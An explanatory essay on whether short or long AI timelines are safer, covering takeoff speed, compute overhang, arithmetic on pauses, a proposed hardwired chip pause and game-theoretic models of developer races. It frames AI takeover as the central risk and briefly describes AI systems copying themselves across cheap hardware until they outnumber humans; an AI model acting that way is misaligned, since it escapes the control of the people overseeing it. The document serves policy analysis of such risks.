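# Whether short AI timelines are safer than long ones

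## What the question asks

In discussions of risk from artificial intelligence, "timelines" are estimates of how long it will be until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Short timelines put AGI a few years away, and long ones put it decades away. People who fear a catastrophe from AI usually fear AI takeover most, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. Most of them have hoped for long timelines because more time allows more preparation, much of it work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. But some think it would be safer for very capable AI to come soon.

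### Timelines and takeoff

The dispute is about takeoff as well as the date of AGI. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined the speed of takeoff as the time between those two points. Both points are imprecise, so the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggests tracking progress in physical technology instead. If in 2028 AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who now improve batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft, how many years of progress at the old human pace would each calendar year then bring?

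People who expect a fast takeoff think that AI able to automate AI research would improve itself in an accelerating loop, become vastly superhuman within months, and soon afterwards produce technology that humans would have needed centuries to reach. People who expect a slow takeoff think the loop will be slower because it must also include chips, factories and the rest of the physical supply chain. Even in Cotra's slow takeoff, the world becomes unrecognisable within years of science being automated. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, only somewhat quicker research. The speed matters because if a six-month lead in AI turns into a centuries-long lead in weapons, the country in front probably gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others.

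Takeoff also varies in smoothness. It could last for years and still contain a sudden jump, or be over in months without one.

AI timelines can be short or long, and takeoff can be slow or fast, which gives four combinations. OpenAI's February 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* reported that many people at the company thought the safest was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". It said short timelines seemed to make coordination easier, and also seemed more likely to lead to a slow takeoff because there would be less of a compute overhang. A compute overhang is existing computing power that nobody yet uses for frontier training, so capability could jump once somebody does.

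In the statement, OpenAI favored starting early and then moving slowly, though it gave more reasons for the slow transition than for the early start. It argued that a gradual transition gives people and policymakers time to see what the systems do, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. It also thought that AGI projects might have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and it expected the last stages to go quickly even if the transition began slowly.

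Support for slow takeoff predates OpenAI's linking of it to an early date. In a note for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already argued that anyone with a chance to influence the speed of takeoff should generally push for a slow one if it leaves much more time for safety work, though they also expected it to bring more competing actors.

Later in 2023, two outside writers gave a fuller version of the argument in a forum post. They argued that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a sudden one because governments have time to react, capabilities do not suddenly outgrow existing safety methods, and developers can use each generation of models to help align the next. They added that such a takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, while there is little unused computing power and only a few frontier developers (companies or state projects training models at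 or near the best current capability). Finally, they argued that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, since researchers then have very powerful systems to study and regulators tend to respond to technology that already exists. Together, these claims make it sensible to give up some months now for extra months later.

The two writers concede that long timelines with an equally slow takeoff would be better still, because they offer just as much time during takeoff and more before it. OpenAI's sentence leaves this out. The case for short timelines is that this combination may not be possible, because takeoff will probably be sudden if the wait is long enough. The following invented risks of catastrophe show how the argument works.

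| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | 20% | 50% |
| Long timelines | 15% | 45% |

Suppose long timelines are five percentage points safer at either takeoff speed, and a long wait leaves an even chance of a slow takeoff, for an overall risk of catastrophe of 30%. If short timelines raise the chance of a slow takeoff to 80%, the overall risk falls to 26%, so short timelines are safer. If they raise it only to 60%, the risk is 32%, and long timelines are safer. The two are equally risky when short timelines raise the chance of a slow takeoff to two thirds. OpenAI's statement gives no figure for how much an early start slows takeoff or how much risk the lost preparation adds, and the conclusion depends on both. Even if short timelines are safer, a 26% risk of catastrophe is still terribly high.

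*Are short timelines actually bad?*, a 2023 forum essay, tentatively sided with OpenAI, but one reader who accepted the two-by-two replied that long timelines with a fast takeoff looked safest. The reader worried mainly about the unsolved technical problem, which longer timelines help with, and the pressure to deploy unsafe models, which a slow takeoff makes worse.

### Three questions under one name

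"Are short timelines safer?" can be a question about prediction, whether worlds where AGI comes early are safer than worlds where it comes late, or about action, whether causing AGI to come earlier would make the world safer. People often switch between these two questions, even though they can have opposite answers.

Early AGI could be good news even if hastening it would be a mistake. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, suggests that the current approach to AI might be unusually safe because models first learn from a vast body of human writing. They gain a deep understanding of human values before anyone trains them to act on those values. A system that learned from scratch to win strategy games would be much harder to make safe. Suppose, again with invented figures, that either the current approach is enough and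 AGI arrives in 2030 with a 10% risk of takeover, or another method is needed and AGI arrives in 2045 with a 20% risk. The early world is safer, but a developer that hurries cannot change which method works and only takes time away from safety research. If each lost year adds one percentage point, a two-year speed-up raises the risk from 10% to 12% in the first case and from 20% to 22% in the second.

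(Forethought itself does not think early worlds are safer overall. It lists the safety of the current approach as the most convincing point against its own view, which is that takeover risk is probably lower on longer timelines.)

The same distinction explains how two claims that seem contradictory could both be right. OpenAI tied early AGI to a slow takeoff, while Forethought and Cotra both expect a slow takeoff to go with *late* AGI. Forethought reasons that if each further gain in machine intelligence is hard to get, AGI takes longer to reach and superintelligence takes longer to follow. OpenAI's claim is about how waiting changes the stock of unused computing power, with the technology held fixed. Forethought's is about what sort of technology we probably have if AGI turns out to arrive late. Only the first kind of claim can support a policy of speeding up.

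Even as a question about action, this one is ambiguous, because there is more than one way to speed AI up or slow it down. A company that spends more on existing chips uses up the overhang, while one that gets many more chips made brings AGI closer and may also enlarge the overhang. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* made this complaint after reports that OpenAI's chief executive was trying to raise up to $7 trillion for chip production, less than a year after the 2023 statement. Slowing down could mean a pause, which stops frontier development for a time, or pacing, which slows it without stopping it.

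The answer also depends on when the acceleration starts. *Are short timelines actually bad?* leaned towards the view that the founding of OpenAI had been good for the world but that accelerating in 2023 would be bad. These views are consistent because they concern different times. A commenter added that the worry about China catching up matters more if the alternative to early AGI is AGI in thirty years than if it is AGI in ten.

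These questions are often confused with the question of where safety work achieves most. A researcher may plan for short timelines because they are more dangerous and fewer people prepare for them, but neither reason makes short timelines desirable. Forethought calls this consideration leverage. It defines the value of work against takeover as the amount of risk the work removes, multiplied by the value of a future without takeover. It concludes that such work is probably most valuable if AGI is two to ten years off, while work to improve a future without takeover is most valuable if AGI is more than ten years off.

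The figures behind this deserve little weight, as Forethought itself says. Two people separately estimated how good a future without takeover would be, depending on when AI research becomes fully automated. One estimated that it would be 29% better if this happened in 2035 rather than 2027, and the other estimated 54%. Both gave 2045 a lower value than 2035, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. They describe several of their inputs as guesses and say they could easily have ranked 2027 highest if they had done the exercise on another day.

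### Safer from what, and for whom

Delaying superintelligence affects other risks as well as the risk from AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) starts from Bostrom's distinction between state risk and transition risk. State risk accumulates for every year spent in a condition, as the risk of nuclear war does. Transition risk comes once, during the change to a new condition, and the main example is the arrival of superintelligence. A year's delay gives alignment researchers another year to reduce the transition risk, but it also exposes the world for another year to other risks, which an aligned superintelligence might have prevented. Delay therefore lowers total risk as long as the first effect is larger. A year of alignment work removes about one percentage point of AI risk, by the paper's guess. All natural hazards together, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, add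 about 0.0001 of a point a year, so they are no reason to hurry. The best reason the paper gives for hurrying is the danger of other new technologies, such as synthetic biology.

The choice also depends on values, so two people could agree on every probability and still want different dates for advanced AI. On person-affecting views, only the interests of people who already exist matter, and decades of delay would be very bad because many of those people would die before advanced AI could help them. On impersonal views, the interests of everyone who might exist later also count, so a small reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh a very long wait.

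### What "short" means in 2026

The meaning of "short" has changed. Cotra recalls that a decade ago people argued over whether AGI was more than a century away or might come in as little as twenty years. Now even people who are fairly relaxed about the risk often talk of five or ten years. Forethought's "short" scenario has AI research and development fully automated by the end of 2027, and its "long" scenario puts this in 2045.

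Forecasts from 2026 disagree. In September OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported strong progress towards its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more cautious when he first announced that target in October 2025, calling it "plausible".

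Dates like this also depend on definitions. OpenAI's target is a system that does AI research under supervision, which is much less than AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Cotra notes on Planned Obsolescence that people with the shortest timelines are disproportionately likely to be forecasting a milder version of AGI. Someone could expect the supervised researcher in 2028 and the more capable AI much later, provided they also expected a takeoff in which the automated researcher didn't speed up progress very much.

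Forecasters outside the company have given later dates and then revised them. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors on the earlier scenario *AI 2027* now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. A few months later, their group, the AI Futures Project, had moved back towards shorter timelines, and Kokotajlo had moved his own median for an automated coder from late 2029 to an earlier date.

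For anyone who believes the 2028 date, the choice between short and long timelines has mostly been made, and the remaining question is whether to add or remove a year or two. The choice is still large for those who find Forethought's 2045 scenario more likely.

### What could count as evidence

The debate so far has relied mostly on informal argument. Game theory has added some rigor to the analysis of races, in which developers cut safety work for fear that a rival will get there first. There are also mathematical models of timing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), for instance, works out when a pause for safety research does more good early than late. Stronger AI models may make the research more productive, and knowledge gained late has less time to become outdated, but waiting leaves earlier hazards unaddressed. A mathematical model like this can show which quantities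 matter, but their values must come from other sources.

Surveys and expert estimates supply some of those values, but *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that these have little to go on, because humanity has never dealt with a superintelligence. Parts of the argument have firmer evidence. Computing power and the number of frontier developers have both changed measurably since 2023, so OpenAI's two reasons can be tested against those changes. The United States and China have a record of dealing with each other over AI. Safety researchers have also already had some extra years, so we can examine what they did with them.

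No experiment can directly settle whether short timelines are safer than long ones, because AGI will first arrive on one date and nobody can rerun history with a different one.

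## Whether delay builds up unused computing power

OpenAI's 2023 case for an early start depended partly on the claim that waiting enlarges the compute overhang. Nobody has yet seen an overhang cause a jump in frontier AI. Support for the idea comes from a conference talk, a few pages of books and articles, many forum threads, and some arithmetic that readers can check.

### Where the idea came from

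Several AI researchers had predicted that hardware more powerful than a human brain would become cheap within a few decades, that the software would probably follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines this prediction.

The two doubted that better software would follow so readily from better hardware. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), his account of their talk, Sandberg observed that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved comparably. He suspected that progress in AI depended on rare insights that nobody can hurry. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

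The speed of takeoff then depends on whether hardware or insight is scarce. If hardware is scarce, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer anyone can afford. Little hardware will be left to run more copies, so takeoff can go only as fast as people build more. If insight is scarce, hardware keeps improving during the wait, and by the time somebody finds the missing idea, there is enough to run many copies of the AI, or much faster ones. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". He concluded that an early takeoff would start gradually and a late one would be sharp, and he found it hard to argue coherently for one that was both late and smooth.

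He suggested that people could try to solve the software problems sooner, slow the improvement of chips, or work on detailed computer emulations of human brains, which might arrive while hardware was still scarce. None of these would be easy. From the beginning, then, the overhang argument could support speeding up one technology or slowing another.

*Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) called the same danger "computing overhang". Once the software existed, AI systems could copy themselves across cheap hardware until they outnumbered humans, and they might think thousands or millions of times faster.

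In *Superintelligence*, published the same year, Bostrom concluded that faster hardware progress was probably not good on impersonal views. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, he thought better hardware would bring AI sooner and let people build it by brute force, with less understanding of how it worked. A larger overhang would also leave less time to respond during takeoff and make it harder to limit how much hardware an AI could reach. Small projects would have a better chance too, and he expected them to care less about safety. The one advantage he saw was that a faster takeoff makes it more likely that a single power ends up in charge.

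Bostrom was wary of faster hardware because he disliked the overhang. In 2023, OpenAI instead took hardware growth more or less as given and wanted AGI to come before there was too much hardware. This makes sense only if slowing hardware is impractical. One forum commenter thought slowing hardware might be easier than slowing software, because chips come from a fragile supply chain spread over several countries.

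### Two meanings of overhang

OpenAI's sentence confused some of its most careful readers. A critic on one forum pointed out that developers could still greatly increase the computing power they used for training, so if AGI came very soon, there would be a large overhang of unused computing power.

The critic suggested that people were using one word for both unused hardware and room for better algorithms. Unused hardware means chips that developers own or could soon buy but are not yet using for frontier training. As for algorithms, the first AGI will probably be inefficient, and if it can find a design that needs a hundredth of the computing power, it can run a hundred times as many copies on the same chips.

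Very short timelines can leave more hardware unused than longer ones. In an invented example, developers triple their spending on the largest training run every year and can't afford more than 27 times what they spend today, so they reach the limit in three years. If AGI arrives after one year, spending can still rise ninefold during takeoff. If it arrives after three years or more, spending can't rise any further, as long as developers keep training at the limit.

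Unused computing power builds up if developers stop training, or if they don't know how to use the hardware they could buy. "AGI in ten years" could mean that people work on it continuously and need ten years, or that they stop for ten years and then build it almost at once. OpenAI's argument is much stronger in the second case than in the first.

The effect of timelines on the room left for better algorithms is harder to judge. The critic thought shorter timelines clearly leave less room, presumably because an AGI that arrives late has needed a bigger computer, so better algorithms could save more computing power. But a late AGI also comes after more years of human work on algorithms, which will already have made some of those savings.

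Modern chess programs need about a hundredth of the computing power that older ones needed to play at the same level, a saving equal to ten years of hardware progress, according to hippke's forum post *Measuring hardware overhang*. The post reports that the modern program Stockfish can play on a 1994 personal computer at the level of Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat the world champion in 1997. However, chess programs based on neural networks did not adapt as well to slow machines, and frontier AI models are neural networks.

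Some hardware will be available for a sudden expansion whenever AGI arrives. Training a frontier model takes far more chips than running one copy of it, so the end of training frees those chips to run many copies. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a 2025 rebuttal on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book against building superintelligence, makes this point. It also argues that an AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power might still be clever enough to invent algorithms and chips that soon allowed a thousand faster successors. A modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so there is a lot of room to improve efficiency. If that is right, an early start would prevent the build-up of unused chips but not these efficiency gains, which are a bigger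 cause of a fast takeoff.

### What a two-year pause would store

Effective compute is the computing power used in a training run, adjusted for how well the algorithms use it. It is the product of how much developers spend, how much hardware a dollar buys and how efficient the algorithms are. Suppose that in a year without a pause these grow by factors of 3, 1.4 and 3, so that effective compute grows 12.6-fold.

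These rates are illustrative. The spending and hardware rates multiply to 4.2, close to the growth that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites for training compute since the early 2010s, a doubling about every six months. The rate for algorithms is more of a guess.

Suppose all developers stop frontier training for two years, then resume with their old budgets, while chips and algorithms keep improving. Hardware becomes about twice as good (1.4 × 1.4) and algorithms nine times as good (3 × 3), so the first new training run has about 18 times the effective compute of the last one before the pause. At the usual growth rate of 12.6 times a year, that much progress would take about 1.1 years (12.6 to the power of 1.13 is about 18). Developers now make it in one step, so the two-year pause delays them by only about 0.9 years.

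| What happens during the two-year pause | Effective compute at restart | Progress made at once | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms improve, and training budgets catch up at once | 159 times | 2.0 years | None |
| Chips and algorithms improve | 18 times | 1.1 years | 0.9 years |
| Only algorithms improve | 9 times | 0.9 years | 1.1 years |
| Only chips improve | 2 times | 0.3 years | 1.7 years |
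| Neither improves | No change | None | 2.0 years |

In the worst case, developers would spend nine times as much on training as soon as the pause ends. They could do this only if the chips already existed, which depends on how companies spend their money during the pause. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the simplest option is a temporary pause that could require companies to use all their compute for inference, meaning running existing models for customers. Revenue from those customers would keep funding new data centres, and much of that hardware could switch to training afterwards. The AI Futures Project intends this only as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume.

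Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict dangerous AI research and the scale of training. If the agreement actually stopped work on algorithms, the jump would shrink from 1.1 years to 0.3 years.

A jump also does not necessarily lead to a fast takeoff. After it, effective compute in this example goes back to growing 12.6-fold a year. If AGI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of the last models before the pause, the restart provides a factor of 18, and the rest takes about 1.6 years of normal progress. If AGI needs only ten times as much, the first new training run exceeds that amount. The overhang from a pause is therefore much more dangerous when AGI is close, which is also when people are most likely to want a pause.

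### Whether the jump is worse than the delay

The overhang is a side effect of delay, and delay is harmful only if this side effect outweighs the extra time. In the 18-fold case, the world gains two years with the models it already has and loses 1.1 years with more capable ones. The pause therefore does more harm than good only if a year with the more capable models is worth more than about 1.8 of the years gained. If only chips improve, a later year must be worth 7.5 earlier ones. If budgets catch up at once, the pause is a mistake if a later year is worth even slightly more than an earlier one.

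A commenter in a 2023 forum thread reached a similar figure. The commenter guessed that making AI a year more advanced now would bring AGI only half a year closer, because investment, chips, products and the training of new researchers all take time, and impressive models speed them up only somewhat. The world would lose a year now and get half a year back later, so it would break even if later years were twice as valuable.

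The same commenter thought that later years are indeed much more valuable, partly because people invest more in safety when the danger is near. But the commenter still judged that faster progress was probably harmful by 2023, and that it had stopped being helpful around the time of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. So somebody who strongly believed that faster progress now means slower progress later did not think it justified hurrying. (The commenter also thought it fairly likely that this judgment would look wrong in retrospect.)

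The half-year guess may understate how much sooner AGI would arrive. Another participant described unpublished work on AI and other technologies in which a large advance did not seem to slow later progress. If the same holds for AGI, a year's acceleration might bring it closer by the whole year. The dataset was small, though, and nobody had done rigorous statistics on it.

Some defenders of acceleration assume far larger benefits. One commenter imagined two equally likely worlds. In the first, the technology makes takeoff fast and alignment is hard, and acceleration reduces humanity's chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the second, overhangs matter a great deal, and acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. The average chance of survival is therefore 25% with acceleration and 3% without it. But nearly all of the difference comes from the assumed rise to 50%, and the commenter gave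 no reason for that number.

The history of other technologies gives this argument little support. AI Impacts, a research group, asked whether there were examples of overhang elsewhere and answered "No". A reader reasonably replied that progress in many technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, so no unused hardware builds up. AI may be different if its progress is limited mainly by computing power, because chips will keep getting cheaper during a pause.

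*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models an illustrative 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Part of the risk comes from each month that a model of a given capability is in use, and part from each advance to a stronger one. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the world waits with a fairly safe model and the compute that builds up lets developers pass more quickly through the later, more dangerous stages. The benefit disappears if the pause starts at month 12.8, and a later pause raises the risk, because by then the world is waiting with a dangerous model.

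In this calculation the overhang makes the world safer, but that result assumes that a given advance carries the same risk however quickly developers make it. People who worry about overhang think three years of progress made in one year is more dangerous than the same progress spread over three. If they are right and the difference in risk is large enough, the early pause adds risk too.

Developers also do not have to use the stored compute to make AI more capable. Compute in the scenario doubles every six months, so a developer that starts a year late has four times as much and can keep to the original pace with one eighth of it instead of half. It could use the rest for safety research. This removes much of the worry about pauses if some rule still limits developers after the pause ends, when they may be desperate to catch up.

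Even before then, growing hardware can make a pause harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower at first needs 12 months to catch up, because it has been getting most of its progress from the leader's ideas. After both countries have paused for two years, a follower that broke the agreement would need only 5.74 months, because its stock of chips has kept growing while the leader's models have not improved. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, and in Gan's example the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months. These figures come from assumed inputs, but they suggest a dangerous combination, in which a pause becomes more likely to collapse as unused compute builds up.

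Even where the overhang argument works, it supports spending sooner on existing chips, but not making more of them or publishing better algorithms. Better algorithms add to the stock of effective compute by making every idle chip more useful. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats Altman's later push for hardware as proof that OpenAI's argument was an excuse. The argument may have been sincere, but the company's later actions don't follow from it.

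Finding better algorithms early, while hardware is scarce, could reduce the danger in the situation Sandberg described, where only one missing algorithmic insight prevents AGI. But developers who already train on the largest clusters they can afford are not in that situation.

### Why late AGI could still mean a slow takeoff

Forethought expects longer timelines to go with slower takeoff, partly because further improvements may be hard to find and partly because of how AI could speed up its own development. AI could improve software, design better chips or make more chips. Improving software is the fastest of these feedback loops, since nothing has to be built, and Forethought thinks AI will probably automate the faster loops earlier. If better software is enough to drive a takeoff, takeoff can come early and go very quickly. If it isn't, takeoff has to wait until AI can also speed up chip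 production, and it then moves at the slower pace of manufacturing.

OpenAI's claim can still hold. Suppose, again with invented figures, that takeoff lasts one year if the technology allows AGI in 2028 and four years if it allows AGI only in 2045. If a pause just before AGI builds up enough unused compute to shorten takeoff by a quarter, takeoff lasts nine months in the first case and three years in the second. The pause speeds up takeoff in both cases, even though takeoff is slower when AGI comes later.

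Forethought's view is much harder to reconcile with Shulman and Sandberg's, because both infer the speed of takeoff from the reason AGI is late, and they give different reasons. Shulman and Sandberg supposed in 2010 that an insight was missing and that the difficulty would end when somebody found it. Forethought supposes that each further improvement is hard to make, both before and after AGI. Recent progress looks more like Forethought's picture, because developers have used more computing power to build better models year after year, without waiting for a single idea. But if the current approach stops working and AGI needs a new one, Shulman and Sandberg's picture could apply after all. The amount of hardware that piled up would then depend on whether people kept buying chips while AI progress was disappointing.

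### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities and institutions proposed a pause meant to let very little unused training compute build up. They call it a "hardwired pause", and three of them explain it in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Once enough of the new chips existed, governments would phase out the old ones so that nobody could use them to restart the race.

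Some of the new chips could have one approved model built into the hardware. Such chips already exist, but few people want to buy them when a better model comes out every few months. A pause would remove that drawback. These chips would also partly address the problem that training chips become free to run copies of a new AI, since they can't run a different model from the one built in.

The plan depends on a concentrated supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it relies on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Large-scale cheating would also be hard to hide. William Fithian, a statistician and co-author, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship model.

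This pause should lead to a much more gradual restart than one that only bans large training runs. Developers would have to wait for factories to make training chips again, and computing power for training would grow with production. But the factories would still exist, and a government that controlled some of them could switch them back to making training chips. The paper accepts that chip-making would need strict monitoring.

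Algorithmic progress is a bigger problem. The paper says the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient, and acknowledges that greater efficiency would make cheating easier to hide. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 after five years and two after ten. Progress would probably be much slower without large training runs to test ideas on, but a decade-long pause still seems to need limits on research as well as on chips.

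The plan is also weakest at the start, because the new chips take time to produce. Governments would first have to find and register the old chips, then check that nobody was training on them. If the agreement broke down in its first year, nearly all of the old training chips would still be available.

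## Whether early AI means fewer developers or a harder race

OpenAI's other reason for wanting AGI early was that coordination seemed easier on short timelines. The company didn't explain why, so others have supplied an argument, which depends on how many developers there will be and how carefully they will behave. Game theorists have modelled races between AI developers since at least 2013, though not to find out whether AGI should come early.

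### The case for starting with a few companies

The two forum writers who set out OpenAI's case in 2023 noted that only a handful of companies were then at the frontier, all of them Western. They expected more to join, because commercial incentives could get stronger, entry could get easier, lagging companies could catch up, and staff could leave to found rivals, as Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI. Frontier training also took so much computing power that everyone could see who was doing it, though that might change.

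Each additional developer makes an agreement less likely to hold. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is about 90% with two developers and 60% with ten.

The early developers may also be unusually careful. *Are short timelines actually bad?* lists "keep the good guys in the lead" among the reasons to speed up, and calls it lucky that the dominant companies respected safety as much as they did. It also expresses hope that OpenAI's hesitation over releasing GPT-4 would make it easier to shame a company that rushed.

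The small starting group matters more if takeoff is slow, because followers then have time to catch up and more developers end up with powerful models than if one company had suddenly jumped ahead. The forum writers thought short timelines partly offset this increase.

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander (2023) guessed at another argument behind the company's strategy. If the careful developers are two years ahead of the careless ones, they can use up that lead whenever they like by slowing down until the others catch up. Slowing down now would give safety researchers two more years with weak models, while slowing down just before AI becomes dangerous would give them two more years with the models that matter most. The careful developers should therefore go at full speed until then.

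### Why speeding up can make the race worse

Alexander didn't believe this argument, because leads had not lasted. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, and within months of OpenAI's advances in language models, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones. Small start-ups soon matched OpenAI's image generator. The research had "just moved everyone forward together", he wrote. If a two-year lead shrinks to six months by the time it is needed, each extra month of study at that point has to be worth more than four months now for the trade to make sense. Companies that have raced for years would also have to stop just when their products were most lucrative.

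OpenAI's charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping, typically once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. That would remove a competitor at the most dangerous moment. But Alexander asked who would judge the odds, and who would decide which projects counted as safety-conscious.

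The usual way to get AGI early is to race for it. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race leaves less time for alignment and takes resources away from safety research. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for competitors to cooperate on safety. Ordinary commercial pressure also works against safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors.

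Success attracts competitors too. In the early 2010s, Alexander recalls, people worried about AI mainly wanted to avoid a race, and they hoped DeepMind, the first big AI company, could take its time. The founding of OpenAI in 2015 ended that hope. A developer that speeds up to keep a careful company in front also gives every other developer the same reason, since nearly all of them think they are the careful one. (Alexander notes that people who make this argument usually mean themselves by "the good people".)

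Developers can end up racing even if they care only about avoiding a catastrophe, because each may think AGI is safer if it gets there first. Imagine two developers, each of which thinks AGI carries a 10% risk if it wins and a 20% risk if the other does. Each developer that speeds up adds four percentage points to the risk. If neither speeds up, they have equal chances of winning and the risk is 15%. A developer that speeds up alone is sure to win, so it expects a risk of 14%. If its rival has already sped up, speeding up too makes their chances equal again and lowers the risk it expects from 24% to 23%. Each therefore speeds up whatever the other does, and both expect a risk of 23% instead of 15%.

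This is a serious problem for the concentration argument, which works best for someone who can speed up the careful developers without speeding up anyone else. The leads Alexander describes suggest that this is difficult.

### How many competitors, and how hard they compete

Two companies that both expect the winner to take everything may race harder than ten that expect to share a market. Competition can also intensify even as the number of competitors falls, or ease even as it rises.

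Waiting makes a given level of capability cheaper to reach, because hardware and algorithms improve. At the illustrative rates used earlier, these improvements together cut the training cost by a factor of 4.2 each year. A model that costs $10 billion to train now would cost about $135 million in three years, and many more organisations could afford it.

But if the leaders triple their spending each year, a follower with a fixed budget keeps falling further behind. Fewer developers may then be able to build the best model at any given time, even as more become able to build today's best model.

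Whether late AGI means more or fewer developers therefore depends on why it is late. A pause that stops only frontier training lets everyone behind the frontier catch up, so the race may restart with more competitors. If AGI is late because it is difficult and expensive, some developers will probably run out of money or merge. The concentration argument is a much better objection to a pause than to long timelines in general.

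How intense a race to AGI becomes depends on how much being first is worth, how close the competitors are, and how much each fears the others winning. All of these probably increase as AGI gets near, whenever it arrives. Developers would therefore also race harder just before a late AGI, possibly with more competitors.

The years before the sprint could make it calmer if developers use them to build trust and negotiate rules, or worse if developers become more hostile. There is some reason to expect worlds where AGI comes early to be more competitive on average, because fierce competition is one of the things that speeds up its arrival.

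### A simple model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first AI, which it assumes will be very powerful. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

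The number µ measures how much a team's ability matters compared with skipping precautions. A mediocre team can win by skipping them if µ is small, but gains very little by doing so if µ is large.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own safety level.

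In the first case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because people knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and lowering its safety makes that win more dangerous, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety.

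When µ = 1.5 and enmity is full, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%. With five teams, each chooses 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%.

The other cases in the paper give the teams more knowledge. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Weak teams therefore take more risks. If everybody knows everything, the strongest team wins and chooses s = Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay in front. With µ still at 1.5, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

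| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% | 0% | 40% |
| Only their own | 50% | 75% | 33% | 58% |
| Everybody's | 52% | 75% | 30% | 54% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk in every row. In the first row, the risk depends only on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are exactly as safe as two with an enmity of 1. A later race among five teams would therefore be safer than a race between two now if enmity fell by more than 60% in the meantime.

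Adding teams makes the race safer in only one case, when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

The most surprising result is that ignorance is the safest condition throughout the table. This counts against the claim that a few highly visible developers make the world safer, but in this model the teams choose their level of safety once and can't respond to each other or make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

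### Models with more realistic developers

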